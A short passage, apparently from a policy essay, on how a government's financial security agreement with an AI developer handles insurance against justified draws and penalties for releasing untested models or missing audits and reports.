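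The agreement should forbid the developer to insure itself against a justified draw. If an insurer reimbursed the $250 million, breaking its promise would cost the developer little more than the policy. Insurers often refuse to cover deliberate breaches, but a developer's own insurance subsidiary might agree to. Insurance against a mistaken draw would do no harm and might make a developer more willing to offer security.

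A government with broad powers to stop releases would have less need for security against an uncertified release. It could still use a letter of credit to penalize late reports and missed audits, for which withdrawing a model from customers would be excessive. If a government lacks such powers, drawing on the security may be its only quick sanction for the release of an untested model, so the sum has to be large enough to be effective on its own.
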